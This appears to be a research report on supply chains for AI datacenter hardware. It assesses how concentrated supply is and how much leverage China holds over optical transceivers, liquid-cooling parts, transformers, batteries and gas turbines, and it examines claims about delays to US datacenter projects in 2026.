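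Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Marvell earlier in 2026, according to Mint's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia invested $4 billion in Coherent and Lumentum together, which implies $2 billion for Coherent. Coherent plans to quadruple its indium phosphide capacity by 2028, according to a headline in Cignal AI's *1Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* (2026). Much of this spending goes towards lasers and other chips, but Cignal AI identifies assembly, testing and qualified production lines as the harder limit on supply.

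Assembly is difficult because a machine has to align lasers and fibres to within nanometres, millions of times, with few rejects, in a module that also has to shed a lot of heat. Counterpoint compares Innolight to Foxconn, the Taiwanese firm that assembles Apple's iPhones, and argues that Innolight's skill at assembling modules at scale is a greater advantage than cheap labour. Hyperscalers also test a new supplier's modules for reliability and install them in a pilot before placing a large order, a process that normally takes several years, according to the Hong Kong draft prospectus. But Coherent has long sold to these buyers, so it would mainly have to qualify new production lines.

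Estimates of the total delay vary widely because they refer to different goals. Counterpoint says that Western firms cannot take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. The vendors who spoke to Fierce Network estimated two to three years for a rushed US plant, and five to ten years to bring the surrounding suppliers there too. These vendors had a commercial interest in discouraging the import ban that the US Federal Communications Commission has been drafting, but their shorter estimate fits Counterpoint's and Cignal AI's. Buyers who accept modules from Thailand or Malaysia should not have to wait five to ten years.

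New factories also need customers who will pay more. One vendor said buyers expect American-made equipment to cost 5 to 7 per cent more, while manufacturers think about 25 per cent is realistic. Cignal AI argues that contract manufacturers would invest only if they trusted the rules to last, and that past policy reversals in Washington have given them little reason to.

American buyers could not avoid the wait for modules of 800G and above by outbidding others for non-Chinese ones. Non-Chinese firms sold at most 27 per cent of these modules, while American buyers take most of them, partly because export controls on accelerators keep Chinese cloud companies on smaller clusters with slower links. If American buyers use 60 per cent of the world's supply, they would still lack more than half of what they need after buying every non-Chinese module. Across all types of transceiver, outbidding others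 would nearly work on paper, because North America took 38 per cent of sales in 2025 and firms from outside China made about 40 per cent of datacenter modules by value.

### Would co-packaged optics shift control?

The signal degrades so much over the several centimetres between the switch chip and the plug-in module that a digital signal processor has to repair it. Engineers can avoid much of this degradation, and save power, by moving the optics closer to the chip. In near-packaged optics, the optical engine (the part that converts between electricity and light) sits on the circuit board a few centimetres from the switch chip. In co-packaged optics, it shares a package with the chip, and a few powerful lasers sit in a separate plug-in unit. A technician can swap a failed pluggable module in moments, but a fault in a co-packaged engine may mean replacing the switch.

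Co-packaged optics would take work away from firms that are good at assembling modules. TrendForce expects the technology to favour companies that can combine chip manufacturing with advanced packaging, and considers Taiwan's supply chain unusually complete because it includes foundries, packaging and testing firms, and server makers. TSMC's platform, COUPE, entered production in 2026. Nvidia and Broadcom are developing switches with co-packaged optics, and the Marvell-Lumentum merger follows the same logic by bringing electronics and optics under one owner.

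American buyers would depend somewhat less on Chinese assemblers but more on TSMC, which already dominates the packaging of accelerators. They would still be exposed to China because the lasers need indium phosphide. Cignal AI also notes that firms in China are beginning to assemble the separate laser units.

The change is also too slow to help in the next few years. Cignal AI forecasts modest use in 2026 and tens of millions of ports a year by 2030, while the industry already ships nearly 20 million high-speed pluggable modules a quarter. In autumn 2026 Broadcom was still showing samples, and Cignal AI found much activity in near-packaged optics "without much deployment clarity". Pluggable modules are also improving. Cignal AI expects production of 3.2T modules to begin in 2028, with Innolight among the leading makers. A non-Chinese supplier that catches up at 1.6T may have to catch up again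 at 3.2T, although each new generation also gives newcomers a chance because every supplier has to qualify its product again.

### Leverage in both directions

China meets the first test of leverage, a large share of supply, for optical transceivers at the speeds that matter for AI. It has at least 73 per cent of sales. That is below the 95 per cent that Clayton and colleagues treat as near-total control, but American buyers make up so much of the market that the difference gives them little reassurance.

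Replacing Chinese supply would take long enough that American builders would need large stocks. If they lost half their modules and other producers closed the gap at a steady rate over two years, they would need a stock equal to about six months of normal use to avoid a shortage. Their stocks are not public, but few buyers can have built reserves that large while suppliers are unable to keep up with orders, and growing demand would increase the amount they need. Three months of idle equipment at a gigawatt site would cost its owner about as much as all the site's modules. Even at $1,000 each, the 1.9 million modules would cost $1.9 billion, or 5 per cent of Epoch AI's $38 billion estimate for the whole site. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that lobbies against the import ban, also says in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on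 Chinese optical networking gear* that accelerators without transceivers could sit unused. Operators could still run smaller jobs on single racks.

The fourth test, how much the supplier depends on its buyers, counts strongly against a Chinese cut-off. The United States provided 61.7 per cent of Innolight's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 57.3 per cent for all of 2025, according to The Standard's *China's Zhongji Innolight nears Hong Kong listing of up to US$7 billion* (2026). Its five largest customers account for 75 per cent. Counterpoint estimates that leading Chinese makers earn more than 90 per cent of their 800G and 1.6T revenue overseas, so they could not sell the surplus at home. Innolight would have no reason to stop selling, so the order would have to come from Beijing. American buyers seem to depend on Innolight just as much. In June 2026 the Pentagon put it on the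 1260H list of companies it considers Chinese military companies, and by July Innolight had seen no significant cancellations. This is weak evidence, because the list does not bar commercial customers from buying.

Beijing would have trouble enforcing a ban on module exports. Modules are small, easy to relabel and partly made in Thailand, so some would reach American buyers through third countries. But a hyperscaler needs hundreds of thousands of identical modules that it has already tested, and resellers would struggle to supply those without the maker's help. Beijing could also stop exports of isolators and other parts, which would slow both Innolight's foreign plants and its Western rivals.

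Washington could retaliate by withholding digital signal processors (DSPs). Broadcom and Marvell are both American, and without their DSPs the Chinese makers could not build most fast modules, wherever their plants are. Restricting lasers would also require Japan's cooperation. Cignal AI considers American leverage limited and describes the situation as "mutually assured destruction". A DSP embargo would be a poor first step because it would deprive American datacenters of modules they need. It looks more useful as a response after Beijing had stopped module exports, when it would do little further harm to American buyers and would threaten the foreign sales of every Chinese maker.

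## How concentrated is the supply of cooling equipment?

No country dominates cooling equipment the way China dominates fast transceivers. Taiwanese firms lead in the metal parts inside the rack, and American and European firms lead in connectors and in the large machines outside the rack. Chinese firms are newer to the top of the market, though some Taiwanese companies run factories in mainland China. Each new accelerator has only a few approved suppliers of cooling parts, but other manufacturers can probably get approved faster than a new transceiver maker could.

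### Why air no longer works

A stream of air or liquid removes heat according to a simple rule:

heat removed per second = volume flowing per second × heat absorbed per unit of volume and degree × rise in temperature

*Cooling Becomes AI's Bottleneck and How Chinese Manufacturers Are Breaking In* (Zhou, 2026) and *Air cooling has hit its limit* (IT-Online, 2026) both put the practical limit of air cooling at 20 to 30 kilowatts a rack. Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, uses more than 190 kilowatts, according to Zhou. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. If the air warms by 15 degrees, a 25-kilowatt rack needs about 1.4 cubic metres a second, and Vera Rubin would need more than 10. That air would have to move through the whole front of the rack at about 8 metres a second. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so the fans would need some 400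 times as much power as in the 25-kilowatt rack.

Nvidia's liquid coolant, three parts water to one part propylene glycol (an antifreeze), absorbs over 3,000 times as much heat per cubic metre as air. It enters the rack at 45°C and leaves at 55°C, according to SlashGear's *Nvidia's New Data Centers Run Way Hotter Than You'd Expect*. At those temperatures, a flow of about 5 litres a second can cool a 190-kilowatt rack.

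The previous generation used both liquid and air cooling. In Hewlett Packard Enterprise's version of the GB200 rack, liquid carries away 115 of the 132 kilowatts, and fans remove the other 17, from parts such as memory and network cards. Alloy Enterprises (2025), an American maker of cold plates, expects such parts to give off more than 100 kilowatts in a 600-kilowatt rack, far more than fans can handle. Vera Rubin therefore has no fans, so a builder who runs short of liquid-cooling parts cannot switch to air. Vera Rubin's cold plates also cover network cards, power boards and optical modules, according to TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026). TrendForce expects the share of AI chips with liquid cooling to rise from about 33 per cent in 2025 to 53 per cent in 2026.

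### From the chip to the open air

Heat first passes through the heat spreader, a metal lid inside the chip's package. Nvidia planned a two-piece lid for its Rubin accelerator, but warping and other problems led it to adopt a one-piece lid for now.

The cold plate sits on top of the chip. According to Zhou, heat passes from a solid into a liquid dozens or even hundreds of times less easily than between solids, so makers cut channels about 0.2 millimetres wide to increase the area of metal touching the liquid. The share of plates that pass inspection largely determines the cost. Many makers braze or solder the plate together, and Alloy Enterprises, which sells a one-piece alternative, considers those joints the weak point.

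Coolant enters and leaves each tray of servers through quick connectors, so a technician can pull out a tray without draining the rack. Each connector has a plug and a socket that let liquid through when joined and seal themselves when separated. A GB200 rack has 27 trays, each with one connection for supply and one for return. At 150 kilowatts a rack, a gigawatt site would have about 360,000 such connections. According to Dasenic's *UQD Connectors*, the standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group, allows a small maximum loss of liquid for each connector size and requires a connector to survive 5,000 uses. Zhou describes a stricter requirement, that connectors must not leak a drop. The main difficulties in making them are precise machining, good seals and cleanliness, because a speck of debris can cause a leak. Stäubli (2025), a Swiss maker, assembles its connectors in cleanrooms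 for this reason.

The manifold, a pipe that runs up the rack and divides the coolant among the trays, is simpler to make, but it must be clean inside and feed every tray evenly.

According to Zhou, the CDU, which circulates the coolant, must keep each flow within about 2 per cent of its target, even though temperatures respond slowly to changes in pump speed and closing a valve sends pressure waves through the pipes. It must also shut off a leaking circuit within milliseconds. A CDU is therefore partly a computer on the building's network, which raises a separate question about remote access. Google's design handles 2 megawatts, so a gigawatt site would need at most about 500 CDUs, plus spares.

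Outdoor radiators can release the heat without a chiller if the air is well below the coolant's temperature of 45°C. In Arizona, where summer temperatures often pass 38°C, operators still need chillers. The market research firm Dell'Oro Group expects chillers to remain standard even at sites with warm-water cooling (*Data Center Physical Infrastructure Market Forecast to Reach $120 Billion by 2030*, 2026). The compressor, which spins at high speed with very fine clearances, is the hardest part of a chiller to make. Cooling towers are bulky but mechanically simple.

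Operators can avoid some of this equipment at older sites. *Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026) describes a rack-mounted Google system that passes the coolant's heat to the room's air, so a building without chilled-water pipes can still house liquid-cooled chips.

### Who makes the parts

The table lists prominent makers by home country. The first four rows draw mainly on TrendForce, Dell'Oro and the companies' own accounts, and the last row lists well-known brands.

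| Part | Leading makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plate | AVC, Auras, Cooler Master (Taiwan); Boyd (US) | Lingyi iTech |
| Quick connector | CPC, Parker Hannifin (US); Danfoss (Denmark); Stäubli (Switzerland); Fositek (Taiwan) | Lingyi iTech |
| Manifold | Cooler Master, Auras (Taiwan) | Lingyi iTech |
| CDU | Vertiv, nVent (US); CoolIT (Canada, US-owned); Delta (Taiwan) | Envicool |
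| Chiller and cooling tower | Trane, Carrier, Baltimore Aircoil (US); Daikin (Japan) | Midea, Gree |

Reliable percentage shares are scarce, and the rankings conflict. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market to Approach $7 Billion by 2029* (2026) ranks Vertiv first in liquid cooling and lists CoolIT, nVent and Boyd as other strong firms. None of the four is Taiwanese. *Containerized data center and liquid cooling development* (2026), from the Taiwanese trade publisher DIGITIMES, describes Taiwan's suppliers as dominant in coolant distribution units (CDUs), cold plates and manifolds. The two probably count different sales. DIGITIMES follows the server supply chain, where parts makers sell to rack assemblers, while Dell'Oro studies equipment for the whole datacenter.

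Estimates of the size of the liquid cooling market vary widely. Dell'Oro puts it at close to $3 billion in 2025, while a JPMorgan report puts systems for AI servers alone at $8.9 billion. A firm with $1 billion of sales would have about a third of the market by Dell'Oro's estimate and about a ninth by JPMorgan's.

Counting by factory gives a different result again. Asia Vital Components (AVC) has plants in Wuhan, Dongguan and Shenzhen that were running near full capacity in mid-2026, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. Some Taiwanese companies' cold plates therefore pass through Chinese customs. AVC has also built 560,000 square metres of factory space in Vietnam. Stäubli makes connectors in South Carolina for North American buyers, and CoolIT manufactures in Calgary.

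### A few firms or many?

Zhou argues that a small group of firms has long monopolised the high end of the market for cold plates, CDUs and connectors, which together make up about 85 per cent of the cost of a liquid-cooling system. Reuters calls the market "highly fragmented". Both descriptions fit because Zhou's covers only the high end.

Nvidia buys the cold plates for its Vera Rubin racks centrally and has named four suppliers, according to Lee in *Nvidia standardizes Vera Rubin liquid cooling, names four cold plate suppliers*. With four suppliers, the HHI is at least 2,500 however they divide the orders, so this niche is highly concentrated by the US standard. TrendForce also lists four major cold-plate makers, three of them Taiwanese. If those four had equal shares, the HHI by country would be 6,250.

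Having few suppliers to choose from weakens a buyer only if it cannot add more, and prices suggest that Nvidia can. TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) reports pressure on the prices of standard GPU cold plates, which has pushed Boyd and AVC to look for growth in plates for other chips and in manifolds. Lee and Wang, in *Nvidia tightens grip on Vera Rubin cooling supply chain, squeezing margins*, describe Nvidia taking closer control of thermal parts. Suppliers with monopoly power don't usually have to accept lower margins while demand is booming.

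The Rubin heat spreader is an exception because the Taiwanese firm Jentech is currently its only supplier (an HHI of 10,000). The spreader goes into the chip's package, so a shortage would stop production of accelerators as well as racks. But those accelerators already depend on TSMC's packaging in Taiwan, so Jentech adds less country risk than expected from its market share.

The number of companies making less specialised products is growing. Tom's Hardware reports that dozens of Chinese companies are expanding into liquid cooling, and air-conditioning manufacturers are entering too. The South Korean firm LG has designed a CDU to meet Nvidia's requirements for backup operation, according to DataCentreNews UK. Takeovers can reduce the number of makers. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Physical Infrastructure Market Expands 28 Percent Y/Y in 1Q 2026* (2026) lists three purchases by Vertiv and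 an agreement by the American company Ecolab to buy CoolIT. Ecolab is mainly a water-treatment business, though, so that deal changes CoolIT's owner without removing a competitor.

### Google's talks with Envicool

A purchasing team from Google's Taiwan operation visited China in March 2026 to discuss liquid-cooling equipment, according to Reuters' *Google in talks with China's Envicool* (2026). The team met Envicool, a Shenzhen company, and planned to meet at least one other firm. Reuters' sources attributed the visit to tight supply. Envicool had already shown a coolant distribution unit (CDU) built to Google's specifications, and a Goldman Sachs report listed Google's fifth-generation CDUs among Envicool's potential orders. Neither Google nor Envicool answered Reuters' questions.

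No order from the talks appears to have become public. In September, China Money Network's *China's Role in the Trillion-Dollar Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that Envicool's shares had fallen nearly 20 per cent in 2026, after rising 244 per cent in 2025, as investors questioned high valuations and competition grew. Hyperscalers often keep their suppliers confidential, so Google may still have bought something.

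The talks are better evidence of a shortage than of Chinese control. Google already bought from Foxconn, Auras and Delta in Taiwan and was looking for more capacity. It has also published its CDU design, Project Deschutes, so that other manufacturers' units will become more like its own. *Project Deschutes* (Kabbani, 2025) presents this as a way to scale up the supply chain. An open design makes Google less dependent on any one maker, but it also helps Chinese firms compete for the orders. Envicool is building up factories in Thailand and the United States as well as Guangdong, so a Google order would not necessarily mean imports from China.

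### Refrigerants and motors

Most AI racks need no fluorinated chemicals in their coolant. Single-phase cooling, in which the coolant stays liquid, accounts for the vast majority of the liquid-cooled capacity now opening, according to Dell'Oro. Propylene glycol, a common industrial chemical used in coolant, has producers in many countries.

Fluorinated fluids matter more in two rival designs. Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a fluid that does not conduct electricity, but according to IT-Online, operators can use mineral oils, synthetic oils, esters or silicone oils instead of fluorochemicals. In two-phase cooling, a refrigerant absorbs extra heat by boiling inside the cold plate. Dell'Oro expects this method to remain mostly in pilots and early deployments until chips produce too much heat for single-phase cooling. Leading GPUs should exceed 4,000 watts by 2029, so refrigerants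 could move into the rack around the end of the decade. Cooler Master (2026) is already developing two-phase equipment.

For now the dependence is mainly in chillers, most of which use fluorinated refrigerants. China is a major refrigerant producer and the largest miner of fluorspar, the mineral that supplies the fluorine. But datacenters need little refrigerant. A chiller commonly holds around a third of a kilogram for each kilowatt of cooling, so a gigawatt site would need roughly 300 tonnes. World production is hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, most of it for air conditioners, refrigerators and vehicles. Chemours in the United States, Arkema in France and Daikin in Japan also make refrigerants, and datacenter builders could outbid most other users for their output. Existing sites could keep running for some time if supply were cut off, because their chillers need new refrigerant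 only to replace leaks.

The most compact electric motors for pumps and fans contain rare-earth magnets, which come mainly from China. Induction motors don't need these magnets, and although they are larger and usually less efficient, large pumps and outdoor fans often have room for them. Dependence on China is more serious for the magnets than for the finished machines, because Japanese and European companies such as Nidec, ebm-papst and Grundfos make motors, fans or pumps.

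### How long would replacement take?

The clearest evidence comes from quick connectors. In 2024 American and European firms were the main suppliers for Nvidia's GB200 racks, while Taiwan's Lotes and Fositek were still being validated, according to TrendForce research on the trade site I-Connect007. I-Connect007's *Blackwell to Account for Over 80% of NVIDIA’s High-End GPU Shipments* reports that by 2025 Fositek was shipping connectors for Nvidia's next rack and mass-producing others for Amazon. TrendForce expected its share on the Amazon system to rival Danfoss's. The last stage of approval therefore took about a year, though Fositek had an advantage because its parent company, AVC, already supplied Nvidia with cold plates.

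There is no comparable record for a new cold-plate maker, but an experienced metalworking firm would probably need one to two years to qualify, while transceiver suppliers normally need several. A factory can test a cold plate for leaks, pressure and heat transfer without installing it in a large network. The design also changes with each chip, so every supplier has to qualify again, which gives newcomers regular openings. Buyers still have reason to be cautious, because a leaking plate can ruin the electronics around it, while a failed transceiver usually breaks one link.

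Besides winning approval, a new supplier must produce in volume, which adds to the delay. The Chinese company EPlus3D reports 50,000 orders for 3D-printed liquid-cooling parts, but its partner's production lines make about 1,000 a month. At that rate the orders would take more than four years to fill, although *50,000 Orders and Counting* does not specify whether other factories are helping. Established firms can expand much faster. Boyd had delivered five million cold plates to hyperscalers by September 2025, and Auras expects its revenue to grow by 60 to 70 per cent in 2026.

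### Applying the five tests

China's leverage over cooling equipment is weak. Chinese companies do not appear to lead in any of the main cooling parts for American AI racks. China's strongest leverage is over factories on its territory, including AVC's, but nobody has published those factories' share of world output.

Suppose Chinese producers make 20 of every 100 cold plates that American builders need each month, and Beijing stops all 20. If producers elsewhere raised their monthly output by 3 plates each month beyond their existing plans, they would close the gap in about seven months, and builders would need about three weeks' stock to cover the shortage. At half that pace, closing the gap would take 13 months and builders would need about six weeks' stock. For transceivers, by the earlier estimate, they would need about six months' stock. The 20 per cent is only a guess, and a larger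 share would do much more damage.

Danfoss and its distributors keep a minimum supply of hoses and couplings and order more than customers forecast, according to Stevens (2026) in *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts*. The supply of large equipment is tighter. Vertiv, which also sells power equipment, had a $15 billion backlog at the end of 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Vertiv’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2026). Even a brief cooling shortage would be expensive, because a Vera Rubin rack cannot run without its cooling and costs about $7.8 million, according to an estimate in TrendForce's *Vera Rubin Buildout* (2026).

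Chinese cooling firms have a large home market, so an export ban would probably hurt them less than it would hurt Innolight. Beijing could also enforce a ban on cold plates fairly easily, because each plate fits a particular board, so a trader cannot substitute one from another server. But AVC could shift work to Vietnam, and American buyers could turn to Boyd.

Taiwan's position looks stronger, given its lead in cold plates and manifolds and Jentech's hold on the Rubin heat spreader. An earthquake or blockade there would interrupt the supply of all three, but it would also stop TSMC's packaging, and builders would probably run out of accelerators before they ran out of cooling parts. The United States has little leverage over China through cooling either. Lingyi iTech's *AI Server* advertises Chinese-made connectors, manifolds and cold plates that the company already sells in bulk to overseas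 customers, so Chinese datacenters could probably buy most of these parts at home.

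## Which power equipment comes from few suppliers?

China dominates lithium-ion batteries and the inverters that connect them to the grid, and three firms from the United States, Germany and Japan dominate large gas turbines. Transformers and switchgear come from many countries, but nearly all the factories are full. American datacenter builders can wait years for either a gas turbine or a transformer, so a long wait does not prove that a few suppliers control the market.

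### From the transmission line to the rack

Datacenters take their power at high voltage because a lower voltage needs more current to deliver the same power:

current in each wire = power / (√3 × voltage)

The √3 appears because the grid carries the load on three wires whose currents peak in turn. At 345,000 volts, a gigawatt site draws about 1,700 amperes per wire. At 415 volts, a common level inside the data halls, it would draw 1.4 million amperes per wire. The heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so engineers keep the voltage high until the power is close to the racks.

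In a transformer, alternating current in one coil magnetises a steel core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in a second coil. If the second coil has a tenth as many turns, it delivers a tenth of the voltage. Makers usually design a large transformer for one site, so they keep few in stock. The biggest units that Hitachi Energy plans to build at a new plant in Mississippi will handle 160 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 160 megawatts (Kowalski, 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). A gigawatt site would need at least seven of them, plus several hundred smaller transformers beside the buildings.

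Switchgear sits between the transformers, and its breakers must interrupt a short circuit within a fraction of a second. Closer to the racks, the uninterruptible power supply converts alternating current to direct current to keep its batteries charged, and an inverter converts the batteries' output back to alternating current. Some sites add much larger batteries to smooth the sudden swings in power demand from AI workloads. These batteries can also let a site connect to the grid sooner if its owner agrees to draw less power at peak times.

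Even a site with its own gas turbines needs most of this equipment. Dvorkin (2026) points out that grid-expansion studies explicitly model power plants, storage, lines and demand, but often assume that the equipment connecting them will be available.

### RAND's vulnerability scores

In June 2026, RAND, an American research institute, tried to measure which power equipment is most exposed to disruption and how much a disruption could slow the supply of power for AI by 2030 (*Evaluating AI Energy Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, 2026). It listed 220 kinds of equipment, of which 113 belong to the grid (61 for generating power and 52 for transmitting it) and 107 sit on the datacenter's own site, including 44 for backup power. It then scored the critical components on a composite of supplier concentration, the number of importers, swings in trade and signs of falling imports, and used case studies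 and hypothetical disruptions to estimate the loss of capacity.

RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that generating equipment is generally more vulnerable than transmission equipment because fewer firms make it and its imports fluctuate more. The most exposed components include steam turbines, gas turbines and batteries in generation, and large power transformers and circuit breakers in transmission. Developers who leave the grid are also exposed, since they need many of the same components. In the report's scenarios, disruptions to generating equipment cut the net capacity available in 2030 by 7 to 31 per cent, and disruptions to on-site batteries cut effective capacity by about 8 per cent.

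Those percentages assume that the disruptions the researchers chose have happened, so they do not measure how likely a loss is. The scores also depend on American tariff codes, which fit some products badly. Geothermal wells rank as highly vulnerable, for example, but the code behind their score covers complete drilling platforms.

In October, after the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment, RAND sent the US Department of Energy a follow-up by Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and Andujar Lugo. *Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System* found that a single foreign supplier provided more than 95 per cent of American imports of nuclear reactors, hydraulic turbines and production-well equipment in 2025. That implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) above 9,000, but the figure has the same weakness as before, because a country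 that imports only a few large machines a year can reach it with one order. The paper presents its indicators as a way to decide what to investigate, and does not claim that the flagged parts are scarce.

### What the United States buys from China

Published estimates of China's share of American power equipment imports differ several-fold. Bloomberg figures from April 2026, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026), put the share at over 40 per cent for batteries and near 30 per cent for certain categories of transformers and switchgear. The US imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in 2022, but Canada, Mexico and South Korea remained the largest suppliers.

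The Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for tariffs, used Census Bureau data for whole product categories. The values and shares below come from Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, and the HHI ranges are worked out from them:

| US imports, 2025 | Value | Largest supplier | China's share | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
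| Transformers and converters | $35.4 billion | Mexico, 18% | 10% | 550–930 |
| Switchgear | $21.7 billion | Mexico, 40% | 6% | 1,750–1,990 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | about $20 billion | China, 59% | 59% | at least 3,480 |

Both sets of figures can be right. The transformer category in the table includes converters and power supplies for all kinds of electronics, so a high Chinese share of one type of grid transformer would barely affect the category's figure. Bloomberg's lower battery figure may include other chemistries, such as lead-acid.

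The 8,000 transformers are harder to interpret. If each handled 10 megavolt-amperes, together they could carry about 80 gigawatts. American datacenters added 8.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). Even though each unit of power passes through several transformers, most of the imports must have been smaller than 10 megavolt-amperes or gone to other customers. The number of imports did rise, but that is weak evidence of how many datacenters would stop without Chinese units.

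Some Chinese transformers may also reach the United States through other countries. Chinese exports to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, and American imports from Vietnam grew by almost the same amount. The coalition sees this as a sign of rerouting to avoid tariffs, but Vietnamese factories that use Chinese parts and purchases for Vietnam's own grid would produce a similar pattern. If all of the increase in Chinese shipments to Vietnam and Thailand had gone on to the United States, China's share of American imports would be about 18 per cent. Switchgear shows no such pattern, because Mexico exported about 90 times as much of it to the United States as it bought from China.

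China has a much larger share of the world market for power equipment than of the American one. Powell estimates in *How Transformer Shortages and System Dynamics Threaten America's AI Ambitions* that China has 50 to 60 per cent of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity. Chinese firms make 70 to 90 per cent of the world's inverters, batteries and control systems, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026). The laboratory also warns that digital grid equipment often allows remote access, which raises a separate concern about sabotage.

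### Electrical steel, copper and battery materials

Transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose crystals line up so that it magnetises easily in one direction and wastes less energy as heat. Powell estimates that China makes over half of the world's supply and describes American output as limited. Producers in Japan, South Korea and Europe make it too, but the mills are at capacity, according to *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion article by an industry executive. A cut-off of Chinese steel would therefore hurt non-Chinese transformer makers, so the United States would be exposed even if it bought transformers only from friendly countries.

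A shortage of one component can also delay a whole transformer. Large transformers need a tap changer, which switches a few turns of the coil in or out to keep the output voltage steady, and bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry the wires through the tank wall. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports waits of three to five years for tap-changer bushings from the German firm Reinhausen. GE Vernova, the American maker of turbines and grid equipment, is buying Trench, which makes high-voltage components, for a reported $9 billion (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026). Any rival that buys from Trench would then depend on GE Vernova for those components.

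Copper is a smaller concern. Refined copper has the lowest concentration score of the minerals in Akimitsu's index, and so many industries use it that datacenter builders could outbid most other buyers.

Batteries depend more on China at earlier stages of production. Large storage systems mostly use lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which is cheaper and less prone to overheating than the nickel-based alternative. By the coalition's account, American plants could assemble about 70 gigawatt-hours of storage systems a year by early 2026, up from 7 in 2023. They could make only 20 gigawatt-hours of the cells, about a third of what the country uses. China makes 99 per cent of the world's LFP cathode material, and in 2025 it restricted exports of the technology for making it. LFP cells need no cobalt or nickel, but they need lithium and usually graphite. China refines 59 per cent of lithium and processes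 about 90 per cent of battery-grade graphite.

Backup power is less exposed to this supply chain because lead-acid batteries meet roughly 90 per cent of American demand for uninterruptible power supplies. But these batteries also depend on China for antimony, which hardens the lead.

### Why three firms can keep buyers waiting for turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan dominate the market for gas turbines, and all three have more orders than they can fill. Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* puts world orders above 100 gigawatts a year and production capacity at 60 to 70. At that pace, the queue grows by about half a year every year. American buyers now wait six years on average. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect capacity of about 87 gigawatts in 2028 and demand of 129.

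The order books are consistent with this. GE Vernova's turbine backlog reached 116 gigawatts in July 2026, and the company was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, reports waits of three years or more at Siemens Energy. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews.

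Gas turbines come mainly from three suppliers, which is a worryingly small number. If the three held equal shares of 80 per cent of the market, they would add more than 2,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. But the shortage is due at least as much to a jump in demand as to the number of suppliers. Orders rose by 72 per cent in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, and factories cannot expand that quickly because they have to cast blades that withstand very high temperatures.

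Buyers have some ways around the queue for large gas turbines. Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months to arrive. Crusoe, which builds datacenters for OpenAI, ordered 13 turbines derived from jet engines, totalling 650 megawatts. Others buy used machines, which can have unclear maintenance records and little life left. Italy's Ansaldo has also re-entered the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Turbine makers depend slightly on China for yttrium, a rare earth used in the turbines' heat-resistant coatings.

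### Why were so many 2026 projects late?

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that nearly half of the US datacenters planned for the year would be delayed or cancelled, and linked this to a shortage of electrical parts and reliance on China. The figure has been widely repeated, but its basis is weaker than that suggests.

The claim traces back to a global estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) that 30 to 50 per cent of capacity due in 2026 would not arrive by the end of the year. Of 16 gigawatts planned, only 5 were under construction. Sightline attributed the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get electricity. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline had counted only nine cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom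 hits delays* (2026) reports that capacity was still on course for a record year.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reject the figure altogether. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, and that Sightline's list is full of speculative projects with no land, permits or equipment orders. Their own forecast for capacity that hyperscalers build themselves in North America had changed by only about 1 per cent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it has a motive to attack rivals, but it is right to object to counting announcements as plans.

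Goldman Sachs expects about 60 per cent of datacenters due within a year to open on time, compared with about 72 per cent historically. The share running late would therefore rise from about 28 to 40 per cent. Even if equipment shortages caused the whole increase, most late projects would have been late in an ordinary year. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports that a satellite survey by the data firm SynMax also found about 40 per cent of projects at risk of slipping by more than three months. OpenAI and Oracle denied that their projects were late, while construction executives blamed a lack of electricians and pipe fitters.

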